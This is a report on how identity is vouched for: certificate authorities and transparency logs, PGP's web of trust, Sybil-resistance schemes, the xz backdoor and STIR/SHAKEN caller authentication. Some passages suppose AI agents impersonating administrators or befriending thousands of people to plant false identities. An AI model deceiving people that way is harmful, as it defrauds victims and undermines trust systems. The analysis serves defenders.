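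This time Google spared existing customers. Chrome would keep accepting Entrust certificates with log receipts dated up to November 11, 2024, and reject those with later receipts. A CA could backdate the start date it writes in a certificate, but it can't alter a timestamp signed by an independent log. Websites could keep their existing certificates until they expired and then switch to another CA, which largely answers the complaint about innocent customers.

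Removing a CA is an effective sanction because a website needs a certificate that works for all its visitors. If one major browser shows a warning, the certificate is nearly worthless to the site even if every other browser accepts it. CAs and browser makers draw up common rules together, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, but these bind CAs only once the makers of browsers and similar software adopt and enforce them. The traditional way to check a CA is an audit, and Hurst points out that the auditors are usually accountants who examine a small sample of evidence supplied by the CA, which also pays them. The logs let browser makers and outsiders examine every logged certificate without asking the CA. The few major browser makers could in principle remove a CA for worse reasons, which is part of the wider problem of who controls root stores.

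### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Logs don't help much if nobody reads them. Cloudflare, an American network company, runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website names for millions of devices. Anyone impersonating this service could see which sites people visit and send them to false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake while testing its systems.

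The first public report appeared on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains the delay. Cloudflare sells alerts about wrongly issued certificates, but its system did not send them for certificates that name an IP address. Cloudflare also received too many notices about its own domains to review by hand, so it had not turned on alerts for all of them. Staff then misjudged two direct reports on September 2 and 3. A third message, to a public mailing list, reached the right team on September 3, and Fina had revoked all the certificates by the next morning.

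Fina had revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. Its staff may have noticed the mistakes or been testing revocation as well. Another stayed valid for more than three months.

Cloudflare has found no sign that anyone misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed one of the private keys, which Fina says never left its control, and a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1. The victim's device would also have had to trust Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. Outsiders discovered the certificates partly by luck, because most programs that use the lookup service don't require log receipts. If Fina had not logged the certificates anyway, outsiders would have had no record to find.

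### Checks before a certificate exists

Other repairs aim to stop false certificates before a CA signs them. A domain owner can publish a DNS record, called a CAA record, that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. CAs have had to check for one since September 2017. From March 15, 2027, they must also obey records that restrict issuance to one customer account or one method of checking that an applicant controls the domain. According to Red Sift, a security company, Chrome's developers began asking for this in February 2026, before the industry voted to require it of every CA.

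A CAA record protects a domain when a CA that follows the rules receives a request from the wrong person. It would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who controlled the signing servers and could have ignored it. Browsers don't check these records when they accept a certificate.

An attacker can also cheat the domain test by diverting network traffic. If the CA's requests to bank.example reach the attacker's machine instead, the CA will find its random string there and sign the certificate. Since March 15, 2025, CAs have had to confirm the result from several network locations, so the attacker must divert traffic in several parts of the internet at once. Since March 2026, they have also had to verify the signatures on DNS answers for domains whose owners have set up signing, which makes it much harder to deceive a CA with a forged answer.

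Neither change prevents a CA's own staff from skipping the test, as happened at Symantec and Fina. Hurst proposes dividing a CA's software in two. One part would check the applicant, and the other would hold the private key and sign only with cryptographic evidence that the first part had completed its check. Outsiders could compare both programs with published source code. This design would make it hard for a typing error to produce a test certificate for someone else's address, but it remains a proposal, and it would move some of the trust to the maker of the chips that produce the evidence.

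### Shorter lifetimes

Revocation is an unreliable way to stop a false certificate that is already in use. If the server that reports a certificate's status doesn't answer, browsers typically accept the certificate anyway, as Hardman notes. An attacker who can intercept a victim's traffic may be able to block the answer. Browser makers have therefore pushed for certificates that expire sooner. The maximum lifetime was 60 months in 2012. Ristić's *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days* reports that Apple imposed a limit of 398 days in 2020, after CAs had refused to accept one voluntarily.

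Apple then led the push for much shorter certificate lifetimes, this time through the CA/Browser Forum. The ballot lowers the maximum in steps to 47 days (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). It passed in April 2025 with 25 CAs in favour and none against (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*).

The ballot also limits how long a CA may reuse an old test of control over a domain. This matters when a domain changes owners, because the previous owner may still be able to use an earlier test to get a certificate. The longest possible gap between a test and the expiry of a certificate based on it is the reuse limit plus the maximum certificate lifetime.

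| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain test | Longest gap from test to expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| March 15, 2026 (current limit) | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The 200-day limit is the one now in force, as *47 day certificates*, a guide updated on November 9, 2026, confirms.

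Shorter certificate lifetimes only moderately limit the damage from a fast attack. If the false Google certificate from DigiNotar had lasted 47 days, it would have expired on August 26, 2011, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it. Shorter lifetimes help more with thefts and errors that nobody notices for months. Hardman objects that frequent renewal is costly and proves little, since a website can keep the same key each time. A thief who has copied that key could keep using it with each new certificate. The cost, at least, falls sharply once software handles the renewals, and a 47-day limit leaves most sites little choice but to automate them.

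### What an AI impostor gains

A cloned voice doesn't help an attacker pass the automated domain test, because the CA only checks for its random string. Even a million attempts at a fraction of a cent each would probably fail if the attacker controls neither the domain nor the network traffic to it. In the earlier formula, a false credential costs c/p on average. Automation lowers c, the cost of an attempt, but p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is practically zero for such an attacker.

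CAs have also been able to confirm control of a domain by phoning or emailing a contact for it. An impostor could pass these checks by deceiving the contact or breaking into the mailbox. The industry is phasing out these methods, and the last of them end in March 2028.

People still run the accounts that control domains. An AI caller could pose as the bank's network administrator and persuade the help desk at the bank's domain registrar to reset the login, much as the intruder did at Clorox. The impostor could then change the bank's DNS records, publish the random string and pass the test from every network location. The CA would have made no mistake, since the impostor would control the domain. A CAA record wouldn't help, because the impostor could edit it. The bank might find the new certificate if it was watching the logs. A registrar's account recovery therefore needs to be about as strict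 as the bank would want its CA to be.

An impostor can avoid even that call by registering a similar name, such as bank-example.com, and getting a valid certificate for it. AI makes it easy to fill the site with convincing text and send thousands of people there. The browser will correctly show a secure connection to bank-example.com, so the customer has to notice that the address is wrong.

Anyone watching the logs may spot a wrong certificate within minutes, although a log can take up to a day to add an entry. A day's delay is short enough to deter a CA that expects to stay in business and fears removal, but it may be too long for the treasurer with an urgent payment order. If the company's security office issued a false certificate in the finance director's name, the treasurer could send the money before the real director saw the entry in a public log. Such a log would work best alongside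 the temporary limits on new keys suggested earlier.

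## PGP's web of trust and the limits of vouching

PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann developed in the early 1990s, lets any user act as an issuer by signing another user's key. Each user decides whose signatures to accept, whereas websites depend on a list of issuers that browser makers choose. The signatures form a network called the web of trust. A user's trust anchor is their own key, together with their judgment about whose signatures to accept.

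### How key signing works

Suppose Ana and Ben meet at a conference. Ben shows Ana his passport and gives her a slip of paper with his key's fingerprint, a short hash of his public key. At home, Ana downloads Ben's public key, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the one on the slip. A false key uploaded in Ben's name would have a different fingerprint. If the two match, she signs a statement that this key belongs to Ben, and Ben does the same for her key.

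Strangers can then rely on these checks. Hansen (2019), who maintains the FAQ for GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, gives an example. He and his friend John Hawley had confirmed each other's keys in person, and Hawley had done the same with H. Peter Anvin. To write to Anvin privately, Hansen could look up Anvin's name in a public directory and choose the key that Hawley had signed.

This works only if Hawley checks identities carefully. GnuPG users therefore grade their trust in each key owner as unknown, none, marginal or full, and these grades stay on the user's computer. The program uses them to decide whether a key is valid, meaning that it belongs to the person named on it. According to GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring*, a key is valid by default if the user has signed it, if one fully trusted person has, or if three marginally trusted people have. The signers'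 keys must also be valid, and the chain of signatures back to the user's key can have at most five steps.

Suppose the treasurer has signed the keys of Ana, Ben and Carla, and now wants to check the key of Dev, a lawyer the treasurer has never met.

| Treasurer's trust in the signers | Who has signed Dev's key | Does GnuPG accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal for all three | Ana, Ben and Carla | Yes |
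| Marginal for all three | Ana and Ben | No, one signature is missing |
| Full for Ana | Ana | Yes |
| Unknown for all three | Ana, Ben and Carla | No |

Now suppose GnuPG accepts Dev's key, and Dev has signed the key of Eva, an accountant. GnuPG still won't accept Eva's key, because the treasurer hasn't graded Dev. The treasurer knows which key is Dev's but doesn't know how carefully Dev checks other people.

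### Two meanings of a signature

Finney's *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions* explains that a signature vouches for a key owner's identity but not for how carefully that owner signs other keys, a difference users often overlook. A chain of signatures through four strangers is therefore useless, even if every signature is genuine. In practice, Finney could write securely only to people he knew and to people they knew. He suggested a second type of signature to vouch for someone's care in signing keys, which people would give only to those they knew well.

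Some people also treat a signature as a character reference. In October 2011, when Linux kernel developers were setting up their own web of trust, one contributor talked about asking Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, to sign his key. Gleixner (2011), in *kernel.org status*, replied that such a signature would only establish, with some certainty, who was using the key, and would not entitle that person to an account on the project's servers.

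Even a statement about identity can rest on a careless check. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, held a key-signing session with 154 participants at its 2006 conference. Wolf and González Quiroga (2018), in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, recount that a well-known developer presented an official-looking identity document from an invented body, the Transnational Republic. Everyone was supposed to check everyone else, which at one minute per person would have taken each participant more than two and a half hours. Wolf and González Quiroga think people only glanced at the documents because so many others were checking them too. Debian later encouraged participants to meet and talk at leisure, which produced fewer but more meaningful signatures.

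### Why few people joined

Most people had trouble with PGP before they had to judge a chain of signatures. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) asked 12 experienced email users to play the coordinator of a political campaign. They had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. Three accidentally sent it unencrypted. Seven encrypted it with only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read it. Only four of the 12 signed and encrypted a message correctly, according to Sheng, Hyland and Koranda (2006).

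Whitten and Tygar did not even require participants to judge a key by its signatures. They warned that PGP used "validity" and "trust" in special senses and automatically calculated validity from trust. A user who took the words in their everyday sense could change a trust grade without realising that this might make other keys valid.

Sixteen years later, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. They asked ten pairs of students to exchange tax information. Only one pair succeeded, after the full 45 minutes, and one of its members had already learned about public-key cryptography. Another participant sent a friend his private key and its password. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." The sample was small, but young university students would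 probably do better than most people.

People who did publish a key often remained isolated. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) analysed 2.7 million keys from the public directories called keyservers, as of December 2009. Only about 325,000 valid keys had signed another key or been signed by one. The largest set in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other contained about 45,000 keys, or 1.6% of the total.

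Even inside this set, the best-connected key could reach only 40,100 others within GnuPG's limit of five steps. That figure assumes the key's owner would trust every signer along the way, so the real number would be lower. Most keys in the set had only one or two signatures from other members, too few to satisfy the rule requiring three marginally trusted signers. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from a well-connected member or from one of the few organisations that acted as CAs within the web. One of these, the German publisher Heise, had signed 23,813 keys.

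### The flooding of the keyservers

The keyservers copied new entries from one another and never deleted anything, because their designers feared that governments would force operators to replace or remove keys. The weakness was that anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key without the owner's consent, and the servers would keep it.

In late June 2019, unknown attackers attached huge numbers of bogus signatures to the keys of Hansen and Gillmor, two prominent PGP contributors. Hansen's key received nearly 150,000, about the most the keyservers could handle. Gillmor reported about 55,000 on his in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*. The signatures couldn't make a false key valid, since no one had reason to trust the signers, but they overwhelmed GnuPG. Gillmor found that checking one of his signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

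A flooded key could also prevent people from learning that its owner had revoked it. Hansen was most worried about Linux suppliers, because flooding a supplier's key could stop computers from installing security updates. He thought the keyserver network was beyond repair and told people at high risk to stop using it immediately. He and Gillmor recommended a new server, keys.openpgp.org, which publishes a name and email address only with the address owner's consent. It prevents flooding by leaving out other people's signatures, but those signatures make up the web of trust.

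### Communities where vouching works

Debian has kept its web of trust going by adding a central team. By December 2016 the web had about 1,500 active keys, compared with more than 4 million on the keyservers. Wolf and González Quiroga call it a curated web of trust because a team maintains the official set of keys and membership carries privileges. Any Debian developer can upload software that millions of computers will run, so the others have a strong reason to check who holds each key. Developers also meet at conferences and share their travel plans so that they can sign one another's keys.

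The team can also require developers to replace weak keys. It set a January 2015 deadline for keys shorter than 2,048 bits, and 252 developers, about a quarter of the project, lost full access when it passed. Wolf and González Quiroga suspect that most of them had already stopped contributing. On the public keyservers, nobody could have made users replace their keys or removed the old ones.

The Linux kernel project uses a PGP web of trust to authenticate its developers. Its guide, *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, requires a signature from someone already on the official list, so that every key has a chain leading back to Linus Torvalds. Staff add updated keys by hand. This suits a project whose members have to know whose code they are accepting, but it would be hard to extend to the general public.

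CAcert, a community that issued free website certificates, ran a vouching system on a larger scale. In the mailing-list discussion *People vs AI*, iang (2025) recalls about 5,000 volunteers who awarded people points after checking their passports. The community trained, tested and audited its volunteers, and had a dispute procedure that iang describes as "scary and effective". CAcert declined after browsers refused to accept its certificates, which defeated its main purpose.

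### One party with many keys

All three communities have a central body that can settle who belongs. Without one, counting signatures can be misleading. In the discussion *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) considered giving marginal trust to every key and requiring signatures from n of them. This would seem to force an attacker to deceive n people, but Gillmor objected that one person can hold many keys.

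John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, proved a general version of this point in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, summarises the result as showing that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically centralised authority. A network can try to tell its members apart by testing them or by asking existing members to vouch for newcomers, and Douceur showed how an attacker could defeat both methods.

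Suppose each newcomer has to solve a puzzle that takes a computer an hour. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with ten times its power can pass as ten members. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine and pass as any number. Everyone would need similar resources and would have to take the test at the same moment, which Douceur considered unrealistic for a large network. (Idena, a later system, did test its members simultaneously.)

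Suppose the network accepts anyone for whom q members vouch. An attacker who controls q accepted identities can use them to vouch for another, and can repeat this without limit. If q is 3, the attacker needs no honest person's approval for the fourth false identity or any after it. An authority can prevent this by checking each person against facts from outside the network, such as birth records.

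PGP offers some protection because the owner of a valid key can't automatically vouch for others. Ulrich and colleagues considered a large attack with false signers unlikely because a victim would have to assign trust to those signers by hand. This is a reasonable defence against unknown names on a keyserver, but a weaker one against an impostor who spends months getting to know the victim. It also requires work that most users never do.

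### Using friendships to limit false identities

Computer scientists have tried to limit Sybil attacks by studying who is friends with whom. Haifeng Yu and colleagues proposed two systems that do this, SybilGuard in 2006 and SybilLimit in 2008. Both treat members as points in a network and friendships as links between them. An attacker can create any number of false identities and link them to one another at will, but can link one to an honest member only if that member accepts it as a friend. If such links are scarce, they form a bottleneck between the honest and false parts of the network.

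SybilGuard uses random routes that pass from friend to friend. A member checking a newcomer compares the newcomer's route with their own and accepts the newcomer if the two cross. In a network of n honest members, two honest routes almost always cross if each has on the order of √n·log n steps, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in a small group.

A route from a false identity has to use one of the scarce links to reach an honest route. Each member forwards routes by a fixed rule, so routes that arrive by the same link follow the same path from there. Members along the path record which identities' routes pass through. For each link, they record only as many identities as a route has steps, so the attacker can get at most on the order of √n·log n false identities accepted per link. SybilLimit replaces the one long route with many short ones of about log n steps and lowers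 the limit to the order of log n per link.

The difference is large. For example, suppose a network has a million honest members and 100 links to the false region. The square root of a million is 1,000, and its natural logarithm is about 13.8. This example ignores the constant factors in both formulas.

| System | False identities per link | False identities with 100 links |
|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | 1,000 × 13.8 = 13,800 | 1,380,000 |
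| SybilLimit | 13.8 | 1,380 |

With 100 links, SybilGuard would allow more false members than there are honest ones. Its guarantee wouldn't even apply, because it holds only while the number of links is well below √n/log n, or about 72 here. SybilLimit would keep false members to about 0.14% of the honest total, and its guarantee holds while the number of links is well below n/log n, or about 72,000. The exact limits depend on constants ignored here, but SybilLimit clearly tolerates far more links.

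### How scarce are the links?

Neither system limits how many honest people an attacker can befriend. In a SybilLimit network with a million honest members, the attacker would need about 72,000 links, or one for every 14 honest members, for the false identities to equal them in number. A group of human scammers could hardly maintain that many friendships, but an AI agent can conduct many conversations at once and wait months before asking for anything.

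The cost formula used for enrolment, c/p, gives a rough price. Suppose an agent spends 50 cents on each person it approaches and one in ten accepts the link. Each link then costs $5, each false identity under SybilLimit costs about 36 cents, and a million false identities cost roughly $360,000. These prices are invented, but they show how much the defence depends on making friendships expensive.

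Evidence about whether AI can win such friendships comes mainly from short encounters. Porcelli cites a test in which participants talked to a person and a program and had to pick the person. When the program was a model with a humanlike persona, they picked it 73% of the time. In the IMPersona experiment described earlier, acquaintances often mistook a model for someone they knew. Both results suggest that many people would fail to notice they were talking to an AI, but neither shows that people would vouch for an AI agent after months of contact.

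The reliability of a web of trust also depends on what counts as a link. A Linux Foundation group tested an app for exchanging relationship credentials at a one-day event in 2026. The 200 attendees made more than 650 connections with one another and more than 250 with AI agents, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*. Nobody was fooled, because the agents represented known organisations and the event encouraged people to try them. But if people add connections this freely, a system cannot treat each one as proof of a close friendship. Signatures that require meeting in person should stay scarcer, because an attacker would have to send somebody to each meeting.

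Punishment is also less effective against an AI agent. In the mailing-list discussion, someone proposed removing dishonest members and the whole branch of people who had vouched for them. For a person, that could mean losing a reputation built over years. iang replied that removal would do little harm if an AI had built the branch. The operator could let the software start again under new names.

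### Jia Tan and the xz backdoor

The best-known case of using a false identity to win trust over years involves xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. An account named Jia Tan began sending useful patches to the project in 2021. In 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. These accounts had almost no other history online, and many investigators suspect that the people behind Jia Tan also ran them. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was publishing releases by 2023.

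In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular private key run commands through the remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it the next month while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. The backdoored version had not yet reached most computers in regular use. LF Decentralized Trust considers a state the most likely culprit, but nobody has publicly identified the people responsible.

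Jia Tan's releases carried valid PGP signatures, which showed that the holder of Jia Tan's key had produced the files. Collin had given that person the right to publish. SybilLimit would not have helped either, because it limits the number of false identities and the attackers needed only one in the right position. The suspected sock puppets only had to make Collin feel that other users wanted him to accept help.

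This operation began before AI agents could have carried it out, and it took years of skilled work to reach one project. An agent that writes useful patches could approach hundreds of projects in the same way at once. It could also give each sock puppet a long and varied history, removing one of the clues that later made investigators suspicious. A maintainer could no longer treat years of good work as evidence that someone had committed great effort to the project.

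A rule like the Linux kernel's, which requires an existing member's signature, might have forced someone to appear in person as Jia Tan. That would have taken more effort and increased the risk of exposure, although a state could send an officer with convincing papers.

*Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, October 2026) cites the xz attack in proposing a replacement for the Linux kernel's web of trust, which it calls neither scalable nor private. The replacement would use personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person without revealing who. If projects required a credential from everyone who posts, and each person could get only one, it could be harder for one operator to run several sock puppets. But the operator could still have used a genuine credential for the Jia Tan persona, and xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin, would still have had to decide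 whether to let that person publish releases.

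## Caller authentication on the telephone network

Telephone companies vouch for callers whom they may know only as customer accounts, whereas PGP users mostly sign the keys of people they have met. If the finance director's number appears on the treasurer's phone, it proves little about who is calling, because telephone networks traditionally passed along whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. Displaying a number other than the one a call comes from is called spoofing. It has legitimate uses, such as showing a company's main number on calls from every desk, but fraudsters use it to pose as banks, government offices and colleagues. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards that American telephone companies must use on the internet-based parts of their networks, is meant to expose fraudulent spoofing.

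### One call, step by step

Suppose the finance director calls the treasurer from the office. The director's telephone company, known as the originating company, checks what it knows about the customer and the number. It writes a statement containing the calling number, the number dialled, the time and an attestation level of A, B or C, and signs it with its private key. The message that sets up the call carries the signed statement and the web address of the originating company's certificate. Any other companies that carry the call part of the way should pass the statement on unchanged.

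The treasurer's telephone company downloads the certificate, checks that an approved CA issued it, and verifies the signature. If someone changed the number in the signed statement along the way, verification fails. The treasurer normally sees none of this. The company feeds the result into software that blocks the call, labels it as likely spam or puts it through.

The attestation level is the originating company's own account of how well it knows the caller. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), explains the conditions for each level. For level A, the company must have put the call on the network itself, be able to identify its customer, and have verified that the customer may use the number. Level B requires the first two but not the third. Level C is for calls from someone with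 whom the company has no relationship, such as a call from abroad that it passes on. The technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number.

### Who may sign

An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the rules for signing and chooses a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv. The Policy Administrator approves the CAs (11 in April 2026) and gives each qualified telephone company a permit called an SPC token. The telephone company shows this token to a CA to get a certificate for its public key, and has to show it again when the certificate expires. The approved CAs are the receiving company's trust anchors, so the Policy Administrator's list of them does the same job as a browser's root store.

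To get a permit, a telephone company needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, an official company number and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database describing how it prevents illegal automated calls. The FCC points out that meeting these requirements doesn't establish whether the applicant is a legitimate business. A fraudster who registers a company and fills in the forms could probably qualify.

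The system is also slow to remove anyone. The Governance Authority told the FCC that it had permanently revoked permits on its own initiative only when a company failed to pay its fees or supply the revenue data used to calculate them. It has also revoked permits after FCC enforcement actions. It says it contacted some companies about improper attestations and they corrected the problem. The FCC knows of no telephone CA that the Governance Authority has suspended or removed, whereas browser makers have removed several web CAs.

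### The fake Biden calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received recorded calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them to save their votes for the November election. Caller ID showed a number linked to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording.

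Lingo Telecom put the calls on the network. The FCC found that Lingo had given level A to 3,978 of them, in effect stating that it had verified the customer's right to use the number, but had relied on the customer's general certification that the customer had a verified association with the numbers it used. Lingo's signatures were genuine, so a receiving company that trusted level A had no reason to suspect the number.

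The FCC proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo in May 2024. Lingo settled that August for $1 million, or about $251 per call, and agreed to give level A only to callers using numbers it had assigned them. The FCC separately fined Kramer $6 million.

### How many calls carry a signature

TransNexus publishes the most regular figures, which it collects from hundreds of telephone companies that use its software. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls carried a signature on arrival, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. The share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38.0% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), then risen to 43.5% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025).

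| Attestation level | Share of all calls received, August 2026 | Robocalls among signed calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

(The three levels add up to 47.5%, which leaves about seven percentage points of signed calls unaccounted for.)

Level A carries some information, since calls with level C were almost five times as likely to be robocalls as calls with level A. But level A is much more common. These figures imply about 5.4 robocalls with level A, 2.2 with level B and 6.2 with level C per 1,000 calls received, so about 39% of the robocalls in the table had level A, the highest level. A company that blocked everything below level A would still let all of these through, although some were lawful, such as appointment reminders.

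TransNexus found that the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. In September 2025, the figure for the worst signers was 89.4%.

TNS (2024), a company that sells call-analysis services to telephone companies, reported that 85% of traffic between the seven largest US carriers was signed in 2023. In its 2026 report, TNS says the largest carriers have made progress against robocalls but warns that a gap in signed traffic between them and smaller carriers is undermining it. TNS also told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave level A to about 8% of calls from invalid numbers (numbers nobody has a right to use), while smaller carriers gave it to 57%.

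TransNexus and TNS both profit from concern about robocalls, and their customers are not a random sample of the network. However, the American Bankers Association found a similar problem when it examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed numbers belonging to 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had level A or B.

### Why signatures go missing or mislead

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet protocols. Older telephone links cannot carry the signed statement, so a call that crosses even one of them arrives unsigned. This often happens innocently, because companies send calls by the cheapest route. But ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scammers also choose old links to remove the signature. A company that does this can say it signs its calls while remaining hard to identify.

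**Payment by call volume** gives some phone companies a reason to sign whatever calls their customers send. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that originating companies are paid by volume whether or not the calls are honest. The problem seems concentrated among a few carriers. ZipDX, a conference-calling company that tracks robocalls, attributed 80% of the illegal calls it analysed to 25 carriers. Other companies could refuse traffic from these carriers, but they earn money from it too. The National Consumer Law Center says that companies kept accepting scam calls from the provider SK Teleco even after repeated investigations had traced calls to it.

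The threat of removal may not deter such a company. Suppose it earns half a cent per illegal call and carries a million of these calls a day, and its owners can set up a replacement company for $20,000. The calls bring in $5,000 a day, so if the Governance Authority revokes the company's permit, the owners can recover the cost of replacing it in four days. Removal deters them only if it comes very quickly or if starting again becomes much more expensive.

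An American phone company that receives a **call from abroad** usually knows nothing about the caller, so it should sign the call with level C. A genuine call from a company's London office can therefore look as doubtful as a scam. Wendt (2026) notes in *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers* that cross-border use of the system is limited to an arrangement between the United States and Canada. Wendt works for Somos, which administers North American telephone numbers and sells identity services.

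Scammers can avoid level C by setting up telephone companies in the United States. According to the American Bankers Association's consultant, most illegal calls begin inside the country for this reason. Once the victim answers, a second call over the internet connects them to a scammer overseas. International recognition of signatures would help honest foreign callers but would not stop these calls.

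### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

On May 20, 2026, the FCC voted to propose stricter rules for attestation. A telephone company could give level A if it had itself assigned the number to the customer, but a general promise like the one Lingo accepted would not be enough. Suppose the treasurer's employer rents its numbers from one telephone company but makes outgoing calls through another. The second company doesn't know who holds the numbers, so it should normally give level B. Under the proposal, the first company could issue a delegate certificate, which proves the right to use certain numbers, and the second could rely on it to give level A. The FCC proposes this mainly for customers that are themselves telephone companies and asks whether to allow it for other businesses.

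The proposal would also ban companies from deliberately choosing the wrong level or selling a better one. Some apparently choose too low a level so that their calls attract less scrutiny.

Resellers are harder to deal with because they know the caller but often have no equipment, so a larger company puts the call on the network and signs it. The FCC proposes that the reseller choose the level and the larger company apply it. This gives the decision to the company that knows the caller, but a reseller working with scammers could choose level A. The FCC also asks whether the larger company might have to sign a claim it knows nothing about.

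Telephone companies would also have to investigate any other telephone company whose calls they accept. They would collect its address, bank details, the names and identity documents of its owners, and details of any recent investigations into it. They would then have to verify this information, monitor the traffic and cut off companies that break the rules. The FCC considers this more practical than equally strict checks on every subscriber. Its robocall database lists 10,872 telephone companies, while the United States has about 471 million retail telephone connections.

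The Governance Authority would have to vet applicants for permits in the same way, investigate suspect CAs and report to the FCC every quarter. The FCC asks whether ten business days would be enough to review evidence against a company. In that time, the owners in the example above would earn at least $50,000, well over the $20,000 cost of a new company. Stricter vetting could raise that cost, and immediate suspension in the worst cases, which the FCC also asks about, would reduce the earnings.

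To keep signatures from disappearing, the FCC would forbid companies from deliberately choosing an old link when a modern one is available. Domestic companies would have to block unsigned calls that arrive over internet links, except emergency and other public safety calls. If a call arrived over an old link and continued over a modern one, the company connecting the two would have to sign it with level C. The FCC recognises that dishonest companies might respond by using only old links.

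An earlier draft, the FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), also proposed ending both remaining hardship exemptions from the system. After the satellite industry objected, the FCC only asked in the final version whether to end the exemption for small satellite companies. It still proposed ending the exemption for companies that say they cannot get a permit.

### Company names on the screen

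In October 2025, the FCC proposed rules for call branding, the display of a caller's verified name. A receiving company can now tell the customer's phone that a call has level A without giving the caller's name. The proposal would require the company to send a verified caller name whenever it reports level A. The treasurer might then see the name of the supposed caller's company as well as a number.

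A name is more useful than a letter grade, but somebody has to verify it. If the originating company verifies it, a company that earns money from the call decides what the recipient sees. ACA International warned the FCC that a dishonest company could ignore a false name or even agree to send one. TNS wants the FCC to fix the misuse of level A before making names depend on it. An industry branding scheme run by the wireless association CTIA doesn't rely only on the originating company, because it requires callers to list their numbers so that it can check them against outside databases.

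Call branding could make a successful deception worse, because a recipient who sees a bank's name beside a verification mark will probably be less suspicious than one who sees an unknown number. The quality of the name check therefore matters more with branding than it does today, when most people never learn a call's attestation level.

### What has changed since

By early December 2026, the FCC did not appear to have adopted either the May proposals or the call-branding proposal. It has tightened access to telephone numbers instead. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet telephone companies will need national-security certifications and stricter authorisation before they can get American numbers directly. On November 19 the FCC also voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications firms from getting numbers directly (Phillips,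 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). These rules may keep some dishonest companies from getting numbers, but they don't change how a company decides that a caller deserves level A.

Two other ideas were under discussion this autumn. *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (Keith, 2026) describes a public rating of how well telephone companies protect customers. This might give companies more reason to protect their reputations, although a company that sells only to robocallers has few ordinary customers who would care about its rating. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices.

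A separate FCC plan would require telephone companies to record each new or renewing customer's name, address, government identification number and another telephone number. This would make it harder to open an account under a false name. Bode reports that 16 groups have objected on privacy grounds. Their objection is serious because the rule would apply to everyone who needs a telephone.

### Who should anchor calls between countries?

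To verify a signature from abroad, the receiving company has to know which foreign CAs to accept. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that governs telephone country codes, is working on a shared framework for this. Each country would designate its own trust anchors, and a central registry would share their certificates with other countries. Wendt favours such an arrangement because a country code already indicates which government has authority over a number.

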